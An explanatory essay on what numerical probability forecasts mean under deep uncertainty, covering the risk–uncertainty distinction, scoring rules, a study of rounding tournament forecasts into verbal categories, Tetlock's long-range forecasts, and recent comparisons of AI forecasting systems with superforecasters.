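# Numerical forecasts under deep uncertainty and the false confidence they can give

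## What a probability forecast says, and what makes uncertainty deep

A probability forecast assigns a chance, such as 30%, to a defined event. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, insurers use them to set prices, and forecasting tournaments now collect large numbers of them on elections, wars and economic growth. People also put percentages on larger and stranger outcomes, such as human extinction. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and intelligence analysts have argued for about a century over which of these numbers are meaningful.

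A 30% chance of rain tomorrow has a fairly plain meaning. The weather service has forecast 30% on hundreds of earlier days, and if it does its job well, it rained on about three in ten of them. By tomorrow night, a rain gauge will show whether it rained. A 30% chance that some new technology will transform society within 20 years is harder to interpret. There is no record of similar cases to compare it with, no instrument measures transformation, and it may be 20 years before anyone can check the forecast. The 30% could be a frequency of something, the strength of somebody's belief, or a more impressive way of saying "quite possible, but I wouldn't count on it".

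### Risk and uncertainty

Most writers start from a distinction that the American economist Knight (1921) made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but an insurer can count how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do some calculations and arrive at an estimate, but there are too few similar decisions for anyone to tabulate the outcomes. Knight used "risk" for the die and the fire, where someone knows the distribution of outcomes over a group of cases. The manufacturer faces "uncertainty", where that distribution is unknown, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to a group.

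Grouping similar cases makes their combined losses predictable. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a regular cost like glass or labour. Fire insurance pools risk in the same way for people who own one house each. The manufacturer has no similar decisions to pool with his own, and Knight traced business profit to this kind of uncertainty, which cannot be pooled.

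In Knight's book, the difference between risk and uncertainty is "a matter of degree only", though later retellings often make it sharp. No two buildings are exactly alike, so the insurer's groups are never fully uniform, and almost any decision can be compared with some others. Knight also described a second way to form a group. Instead of looking for similar factories, one could collect a manufacturer's past judgments on all sorts of matters and see how often he was right. Knight thought that people do this constantly when they decide whom to hire and what to pay, though he doubted that anyone could turn it into a definite statistic. He still called it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct.

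The British economist John Maynard Keynes took a stricter view. In *The General Theory of Employment*, which restated his theory for its critics, Keynes (1937) ranked matters by how uncertain they are. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is "only moderately" so. He considered the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the time a new invention takes to become obsolete the most uncertain. He wrote of such things that "We simply do not know", and that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability. The two forecasts above concern matters of almost exactly this kind.

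People have to act even when they don't know what will happen, and Keynes described how they do it. They assume that the present will continue, treat current prices as a correct summary of the future, and copy the majority. The resulting opinion looks settled but can collapse suddenly. When many forecasters agree on a figure, they too may mainly be copying one another.

Keynes asserted that such numbers have no basis, but he did not check whether people who offered them did any better than chance. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues group him with John Stuart Mill, who held that probabilities "are of no real value" unless they rest on large volumes of reliable data. They answer that a judgment can be unscientific in this sense and still contain information, and that whether it does is an empirical question.

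### Probability as a degree of belief

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Ramsey had already given a different reply to Keynes before 1937. Keynes had argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that probability is an objective logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and that some of these relations have no numerical value. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey said that he could not perceive any such relations and suspected that nobody else could either. Everyone agrees that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, but nobody can list the evidence behind that figure. A purely logical relation ought to be easiest to see in the simplest cases, yet people have no idea what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue". Ramsey thought that when people are asked for a probability, they really consider how confident they would be.

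On this view, a probability measures a person's confidence, which philosophers now call a credence. Ramsey admitted that the measurement is rough. He compared it to the time between two events. Since Einstein, that interval has had no exact meaning until someone specifies how to measure it, but it still works well enough for most purposes.

Bets can measure a person's credence. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the technology transforms society within 20 years and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay at most 30 cents for it has a credence of 30%. This measure is imperfect because a dollar matters less to the rich and some people dislike gambling. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage therefore worked from choices in general. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single probability for every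 event and a value for every outcome.

The Italian mathematician de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, gave the betting view its main rule, which he called coherence. Suppose the same person would pay 30 cents for the ticket on transformation and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is *no* transformation. If a bookmaker sells them both, they pay $1.10 and get back exactly $1, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens. Prices of 30 and 70 cents would remove this guaranteed loss. De Finetti argued that if a person's credences break the ordinary laws of probability, there is always some set of bets they would accept that guarantees them a loss.

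So the second 30% does have a meaning: it reports the odds at which the speaker would bet. How much has that achieved? Less than it may seem, I think most critics would answer, because coherence only constrains how a person's numbers fit together. Prices of 3 and 97 cents are just as safe from the bookmaker as 30 and 70, and nothing in the betting argument favours one pair over the other. Knight could have accepted nearly all of it. He agreed that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into the form "a successes in b trials" and treats it like any other odds. His complaint was about what stands behind the fraction. (Some philosophers also deny that a reasonable belief must come down to one number, and allow a range of them, an imprecise credence.)

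### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts have a wider notion than Knight's. The usual definition of deep uncertainty goes back to Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, any of these:

- **The model.** Does a new technology spread as electricity did, over decades and with a lot of rebuilding of factories, or does it follow some quicker path for which history offers no pattern?
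- **The probabilities.** Two people may share the slow, electricity-like model and still disagree about how likely it is that costs fall by half in ten years.
- **The values.** Two people may even expect the same future, say one with far less paid work in it, and disagree about whether that would be a gain or a disaster.

A rain forecast involves little deep uncertainty. Meteorologists agree on the physics and have long records to check their probabilities against. A farmer and a wedding party want opposite weather, but each can plan without persuading the other. That is harder when the forecast is about a transformation of society, which would affect everyone at once.

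In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on what they call severe uncertainty, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) extend the 2003 definition to include doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct and about the ethical questions that an uncertain situation raises. They also mention other names in use, such as "radical", "fundamental" and "genuine" uncertainty, which can make it hard to tell whether two authors disagree or just use different words.

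The words "cannot agree" in the RAND definition make deep uncertainty a condition that a group can be in. Ten experts may each have a precise, coherent credence, anywhere from 2% to 90%, and be ready to bet on it, but the committee that has to act on their advice is still deeply uncertain. Ramsey and Savage can therefore be right about individuals while the policy analysts' problem remains, which is one reason the analysts developed decision methods that do not depend on a single agreed probability.

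### How to score a forecaster

A single probability forecast can hardly ever be proved wrong. If it rains after a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster can fairly reply that 30% is not zero. The solution, which Knight glimpsed, is to assess many forecasts by the same person together.

Two qualities matter. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that don't. (Technical papers often call this "resolution", which is confusing, since forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question.)

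The most common overall measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for one question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.

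The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. For the 70% forecast, it is about 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if it does not. The log and Brier scores mostly agree for mid-range probabilities but differ near 0 and 1. Suppose one person gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, which are almost the same, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The choice of score therefore matters when ranking forecasts of unlikely but very bad outcomes.

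Under both scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If they say 90% to sound more decisive, their expected score worsens to 0.25.

The Brier score also splits into parts, and the split shows what a forecaster is good at:

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate uncertainty − discrimination

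The parts are computed by first grouping the forecasts by the probability they state. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all events that happened. The forecaster has no influence on it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and b. Both averages weight groups by their size.

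Three hypothetical forecasters each give a daily chance of rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Ana says 30% every day. Ben says 90% on 20 days, and it rains on 18 of those. He says 15% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 12. Carla says 100% on the 20 days when Ben says 90%, and 0% on the rest.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Base-rate uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
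|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they add very little to what an almanac provides. She gives wet and dry days the same probability, so she never helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. "Well calibrated" is therefore weak praise on its own. Carla is overconfident but still beats Ana by a clear margin, since she can tell wet days from dry ones. Under the log score, though, Carla's result is infinitely bad because she called rain impossible on 12 days when it rained.

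Even Ana's modest strategy is hard to apply to the transforming technology, because she needs a base rate and it is far from obvious which past cases she should count.

### What a question needs

This scoring can begin only once the question resolves, meaning that someone settles it as yes or no by rules fixed in advance. The question therefore needs an event, a date and a judge. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity sponsored tournaments from 2011 that used such questions. According to Friedman and colleagues, they included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date and whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter.

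Wording a forecast question well is harder than it looks. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will this country have nuclear weapons?" fails because it doesn't specify whether undeclared weapons count. Most analysts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, for example, but Israel has never said so. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock instead asked forecasters whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with evidence of at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 or 25 years.

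The meaning of a probability forecast depends on the period it covers. If an event has the same chance f every year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. By the same formula, a 30% chance over 20 years is equivalent to roughly 1.8% a year. A forecaster who finds one of these figures reasonable and the other absurd has not yet settled on a belief.

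The forecast "A technology will transform society within 20 years" has a rough deadline, but no definite event and no one to judge whether it happened. A more precise version would be "The World Bank will report growth in world output above 10% for at least one calendar year before the end of 2046." A clairvoyant could answer that, but it may no longer be the question people had in mind, since a society might change beyond recognition while its output grew at the usual pace. The precise version will also resolve only once, so it can add only one entry to a forecaster's record, two decades from now. Until then, a listener who wants to know how much to trust the 30% has to look at how the same forecaster did on questions that resolved sooner, and decide how much that skill carries over to this one.

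## What exact percentages add to words such as "likely"

Many people whose job is to judge uncertain events avoid percentages, even for questions that will resolve within months. They write "likely", "a real possibility" or "we assess that" instead, often because they think an exact figure would imply more knowledge than they have. Researchers can measure whether an exact figure adds anything, at least for short-range questions.

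### "A fair chance"

In 1961, US President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the officers agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but the written report gave the plan only "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, assumed readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good and approved the invasion, which failed within days. Sixteen years later, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. Kennedy might still have approved the invasion if the report had included the 30% figure, but he would have known how likely the officers thought it was to succeed.

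An agreed vocabulary could have prevented this misunderstanding even if Gray had given no percentage. Since 2015, an official US directive has assigned ranges to seven standard levels of likelihood, including 20–45% for "unlikely", 45–55% for "roughly even chance" and 55–80% for "likely". If Gray had written "unlikely" and Kennedy had known the range, Kennedy would have learned nearly as much as from "30%". The Bay of Pigs therefore supports giving words fixed meanings more strongly than it supports using exact numbers.

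But analysts don't always use the agreed words. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a chart of the standard phrases, but its key judgments used none of them. Instead, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Strictly speaking, confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, so an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But Friedman and colleagues think many analysts use confidence as another word for probability, which gives their readers only three levels: low, moderate and high.

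### What makes precision false

In the 2006 edition of his leading textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He thought that analysts who choose between such figures are going by gut feeling, and that policymakers would see precision that does not exist. The US National Intelligence Council likewise said in 2007 that it used phrases because precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

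False precision means stating a number more finely than the evidence or the forecaster's skill supports. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a ceasefire by June at 63.4%, but events they have put at 60%, 63% and 65% have happened equally often. The last digits are then false precision, though the forecast may still be as accurate as anyone could make it.

Excessive precision is a different fault from inaccuracy and overconfidence. Someone who says "probably" about ceasefires that almost never happen is inaccurate without being precise. Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too extreme, such as 95% for events that happen 75% of the time. Someone who answers 51.37% to every question is far too precise but hardly overconfident, because that figure is close to even odds.

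These distinctions suggest a way to answer Lowenthal. Rounding off the finer digits should make a forecaster's scores worse if those digits carry information, and should make little difference if they are noise. Rounding can even improve the scores of overconfident people, because it pulls a forecast of 99% back toward the middle of a wider category.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In 2018, Friedman and colleagues published the first systematic test of this kind. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for the US intelligence forecasting tournaments that began in 2011. Over four years, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project randomly assigned some participants to teams and gave some an hour of training on topics such as base rates. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters". They generally kept their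 lead in later years, so luck alone cannot explain their success.

All the participants gave percentages, which the researchers then rounded to the midpoints of wider categories to imitate vaguer language. The phrase "we assess that" implies only that something is more likely than not, so the two-category version changed forecasts above 50% to 75% and those below 50% to 25%. The three-category version, for low, moderate and high confidence, rounded forecasts to 16.7%, 50% or 83.3%. With the seven official phrases, 60% and 70% both became 67.5%. The researchers also tried seven categories of equal width, as on another official chart.

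They recalculated each group's Brier score on every question and worked out the percentage by which it had worsened. They treated each question, rather than each forecast, as one observation because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The table gives the mean worsening across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official phrases |
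|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained teams | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Two or three categories are clearly too few, since even untrained people working alone could make finer distinctions than "we assess that" can express. Using seven categories avoids most of the loss in accuracy. Across the whole group, the official phrases worsened Brier scores by less than 1%. For the group's average score of 0.153, that is a difference of about 0.001, which would rarely change a decision.

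The 562% increase in superforecasters' Brier scores is an average of percentage increases on separate questions, some of them enormous because the original scores were close to zero. It cannot describe their overall score, because a 562% increase on their mean of 0.093 would be about 0.62, and someone who only ever answers 25% or 75% cannot score worse than 0.5625. If a forecaster says 98% and the event happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as much, although the loss is only about 0.06 on the Brier scale. Questions like this inflate the mean, so the median increase of 141.7% is a better guide to a typical question, where the superforecasters' score still more than doubled.

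### Why the best forecasters lose most

Some algebra helps to explain the pattern. Let p be the true chance of an event and r the probability that the forecaster reports. The Brier score is (1 − r)² with chance p and r² otherwise, so the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term on the right, p(1 − p), without better information. It is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The second term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than p.

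If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 97% chance, the unavoidable part of the expected score is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291. With three categories, the forecast is rounded to 83.3%, which adds about 0.0187 and makes the expected score 64% worse. If the true chance is 60%, the unavoidable part is 0.24, and rounding to 50% adds 0.01, which makes the expected score only about 4% worse.

Skilled forecasters can correctly identify more events as nearly certain or nearly impossible, so their forecasts lose more accuracy when expressed in vague words. When Friedman and colleagues applied the seven equal categories to superforecasters' forecasts, scores worsened by a median of 32.2% for forecasts in the top and bottom categories, but by only 1.0% for those near the middle.

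This also explains why the official phrases did so much better than seven equal categories. The top equal category runs from about 86% to 100%, so forecasts of 88% and 99% are both rounded to 93%. The official scale uses "almost certain" only for 95–99% and compensates with a wider range for "likely". An organisation that insists on using words can therefore lose less information by making its categories narrowest near the ends of the scale.

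For people who weren't superforecasters, rounding extreme forecasts to the seven equal categories made the mean Brier score worse but slightly improved the median. Under the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the mean and the median, as one would expect if many of the extreme forecasts were overconfident. Nearly a fifth of all forecasts in the data were exactly 0% or 100%, and few people know enough about world politics to be that certain so often.

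### Six in ten or seven in ten?

Lowenthal's own example, the choice between 6 in 10 and 7 in 10, lies in the part of the scale where precision matters least, and the choice carried some information but not much. If an event has a 70% chance and an analyst says 60%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.22, or just under 5%. Both figures fall inside one of the equal categories, which covers 57% to 71%. Rounding every forecast in that range to about 64% made scores a little over 2% worse for all forecasters together. Superforecasters' scores worsened by a mean of 7.0% and a median of 4.1%.

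A difference this small is also hard to see in any one person's record. Suppose two forecasters face many independent events, each with a true chance of 70%, and one always answers 70% while the other always answers 60%. The first scores better by 0.01 per question on average, but on a single question luck typically moves the difference between their scores by about nine times that amount. They would need roughly 340 questions before the expected gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a difference from chance. An analyst with 50 resolved forecasts cannot tell whether such a distinction is worth making.

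The same problem affects attempts to count how many levels a person can tell apart. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding no longer worsened someone's scores by a statistically detectable amount. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters, and the researchers' statistical model gives fewer than four for other people with average scores. These figures are better read as minimums, because rounding may still have worsened scores by an amount too small to detect. People who answered more questions had higher counts, but the researchers could not tell how much of this came from practice rather than the larger sample.

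The ability to make finely graded forecasts does not seem to be confined to people who are good with numbers. Sherman Kent, an early head of intelligence estimates at the CIA, divided his colleagues into "mathematicians" and "poets" according to how they felt about stating odds. In the tournament data, numeracy and education had no detectable connection with how finely people could forecast, once the researchers controlled for overall skill. The hour of training was associated with about two-thirds of an extra category, and working in a team added about a third. There is no obvious reason to excuse Kent's "poets" from giving percentages if they are willing to practise.

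### How far the result reaches

On average, participants made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but they had no questions that ran for many years. Every question had to be clear enough for a judge to settle, and all of them were about future events. Intelligence agencies must also estimate present facts, such as whether a terrorist is hiding in a particular house.

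The forecasters in the data gave numbers, not words. The researchers rounded those numbers and scored the midpoints, as if every reader of "likely" would think of the middle of the official range. But Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" was far from what Gray meant, so for badly defined phrases the real loss may be larger than the rounding test suggests. How readers react to an exact number also matters, but forecasters' scores don't measure that.

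A later methodological essay, *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, rejects rounding as a way to measure a forecaster's precision, partly because rounding changes some forecasts more than others. With two categories, a forecast of 51% becomes 75%, while a forecast of 75% stays the same. In a small sample, the score can therefore rise or fall depending on where the category boundaries lie.

The essay recommends adding random noise to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead, and checking how much noise it takes to worsen the score. Doubling the odds moves a 50% forecast to 67%, but a 98% forecast only to 99%. Noise added this way therefore changes forecasts less near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point matters more. Even with this method, the limit of useful precision was hard to find.

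This is a serious objection to exact counts such as 11.3 categories. It is weaker against the comparison with intelligence phrases, because those phrases are categories with boundaries and the comparison covers hundreds of questions.

### AI forecasters

Since those tournaments, AI systems have joined the best short-range forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20.03 points.

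Metaculus calculates the points by dividing the professionals' probability for what actually happened by the bots' probability, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. If the bots gave the outcome 50%, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave it about 61%, and a 0.26-point lead means they typically gave it 50.1%.

Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

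In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on the same leaderboard. On 20 August 2026, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, as de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. When the contest ended in September, AI systems finished first and second. No AI had won before, according to the news agency AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

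Another comparison, ForecastBench, also shows a near tie. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on its index, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event that happens and 31.1% to each event that doesn't. Such a person would have a Brier score of about 0.097.

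The AI models and the superforecasters they tied with did not answer the same questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It adjusts statistically for the difficulty of newer questions, but that adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

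*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, raised further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Many questions concerned things a system can look up and extrapolate, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

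Good Judgment also suspects that the top systems copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. When researchers showed these prices to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A forecast copied from a market may be accurate, but the credit belongs mostly to the people who traded there. Nobody has shown that the top systems do this, and the Metaculus results are harder to dismiss because the professionals there answered the same questions as the systems in the same season.

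A tied score with superforecasters doesn't show how many digits of an AI system's forecasts are informative. The superforecasters' results give reason to expect that coarse rounding would make an equally accurate system's forecasts somewhat worse, but they don't justify trusting its second decimal place. An AI can produce 61.37% as easily as 60%, and only a test of its own resolved forecasts would show whether the extra digits help.

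The contests also leave out some of the questions people most want answered. A government may want to know how a policy would change the crime rate, which requires one forecast with the policy and one without it. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

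Both human and AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Even good forecasters will sometimes give a 5% chance to something that then happens, but Alexander describes this case as part of a pattern in which forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

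Finally, these contests are short. The questions in the summer Metaculus round ran from May to August 2026, so even a perfect result would have been evidence about forecasts a few months ahead. Many of the percentages people quote about politics and technology concern the next 10 or 20 years.

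## How far ahead forecasts of politics, society and technology stay informative

In the 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. As Harford recounts, this raised the question of what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock began asking specialists for probabilities on political and economic events up to five years ahead, both inside and outside their fields, and waited to see who was right. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many people know the book only through a joke about a chimpanzee that misstates its findings.

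### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock's book found that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields who were answering outside their own subject. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that projected past frequencies into the future. The book did not show that experts were no better than chance. Yet the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, says Tetlock reported that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", and in 2012 the *New York Times* published an article titled "Political Scientists Are Lousy Forecasters". Tetlock and colleagues object that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

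Simple rules can be much harder to beat than a chimpanzee guessing at random. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether a particular government will fall within a year, and 10 of the governments do fall. Random guessing is equivalent to answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Always predicting "no change", a 0% chance, scores 0.10, and always answering with the base rate of 10% scores 0.09. An expert who scores 0.12 does much better than random guessing but worse than either rule.

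A forecast should count as informative only if it is more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that things will stay as they are or that a trend will continue. Anyone can apply those rules without consulting a forecaster.

Tetlock also found that accuracy fell as events became more distant in time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of outcome. His book presented no data on forecasting more than five years ahead, so it did not show that such forecasting is futile.

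### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock also collected a few longer-range forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions. The last of these questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2024.

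The researchers chose topics on which long-range forecasters had a fair chance. They asked about nuclear programmes and borders, which change slowly, and only in countries where a change was at least plausible. Asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would be too easy. Asking who will be US president in 25 years would only show that forecasters fail, because hardly anyone could name the person. Over 25 years, change came in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

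The table shows the average Brier scores. The specialists had postgraduate training or had published on the topic, and the others were highly educated generalists. The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | "No change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
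| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 over all three horizons, and the generalists 0.057. The specialists were better at distinguishing the countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years from those that did not. They gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%.

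Specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists about countries acquiring nuclear weapons. When a specialist put the chance of a new nuclear-armed state above 50%, the forecast was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since a frightening subject makes the people who study it more important.

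Expertise made no such difference to the border forecasts, where specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092. Both groups gave an average probability of 14% to border changes that did not happen within 25 years. For changes that did happen, specialists gave an average of 37% and generalists 41%.

The border forecasts also lost accuracy faster, with error growing 2.5 times as much per year as in the nuclear forecasts. A rise in the difficulty of border questions as more borders changed can't explain this difference, because the base-rate rule's score worsened by the same amount, 0.08, on both topics between 5 and 25 years. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base-rate rule's at five years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. The nuclear specialists still had half the error of the base-rate rule after 25 years.

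### How much 47 forecasters can prove

This is rare evidence of skill in forecasting so far ahead, but it is thin. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told people to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of judgments were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of getting the bomb looks the same in the data as someone who thought it impossible.

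There were even fewer events than forecasters. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Because Tetlock asked about several horizons in two different years, these three countries produced ten "yes" outcomes in the data, five of them for Pakistan. Pakistan's tests also followed India's, so those two events were not independent. Statistical tests that count every combination of country, year and horizon as a separate observation make the result look firmer than it is.

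Tetlock and colleagues offer two results against the objection that the nuclear specialists were lucky or merely ruled out obvious non-candidates such as Sweden and Brazil. The specialists stayed ahead when the researchers scored only the three countries that got the bomb, but this is weak support because leaving out every country that did not get it favours whoever gave the higher probabilities. In a fairer test of whether the specialists could tell the serious cases apart, the researchers added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which had seemed dangerous but did not become nuclear powers, and the specialists still led.

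The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger. On a separate set of questions about nuclear war, the specialists had estimated in 1997 a 5% chance on average that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years, and the generalists 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year war questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

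Nobody can tell from a single run of history which group was closer to the true risk. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would have been about 28% (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28). The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimates.

Tetlock and colleagues accept that they asked easy questions about a calm period. Their result still refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything in politics decades ahead. But it does not show how reliable a 25-year forecast on another subject would be, and the border questions suggest that expertise may not make such a forecast more accurate.

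### Social trends one year ahead

Another problem for social scientists is that many of the things they study, such as political polarization and life satisfaction, have no dramatic events to forecast. These measures move up and down a little from month to month, so a forecaster has to predict their level. The natural benchmarks for those forecasts are three very simple statistical models.

Suppose a survey's life-satisfaction score has averaged 7.0 over the past three years, now stands at 6.8, and has been falling by 0.01 a month. The historical mean gives a forecast of 7.0 for a year from now. A random walk, which assumes that future changes are unpredictable, gives 6.8. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives 6.68. None of these models uses any information about what makes people satisfied with their lives.

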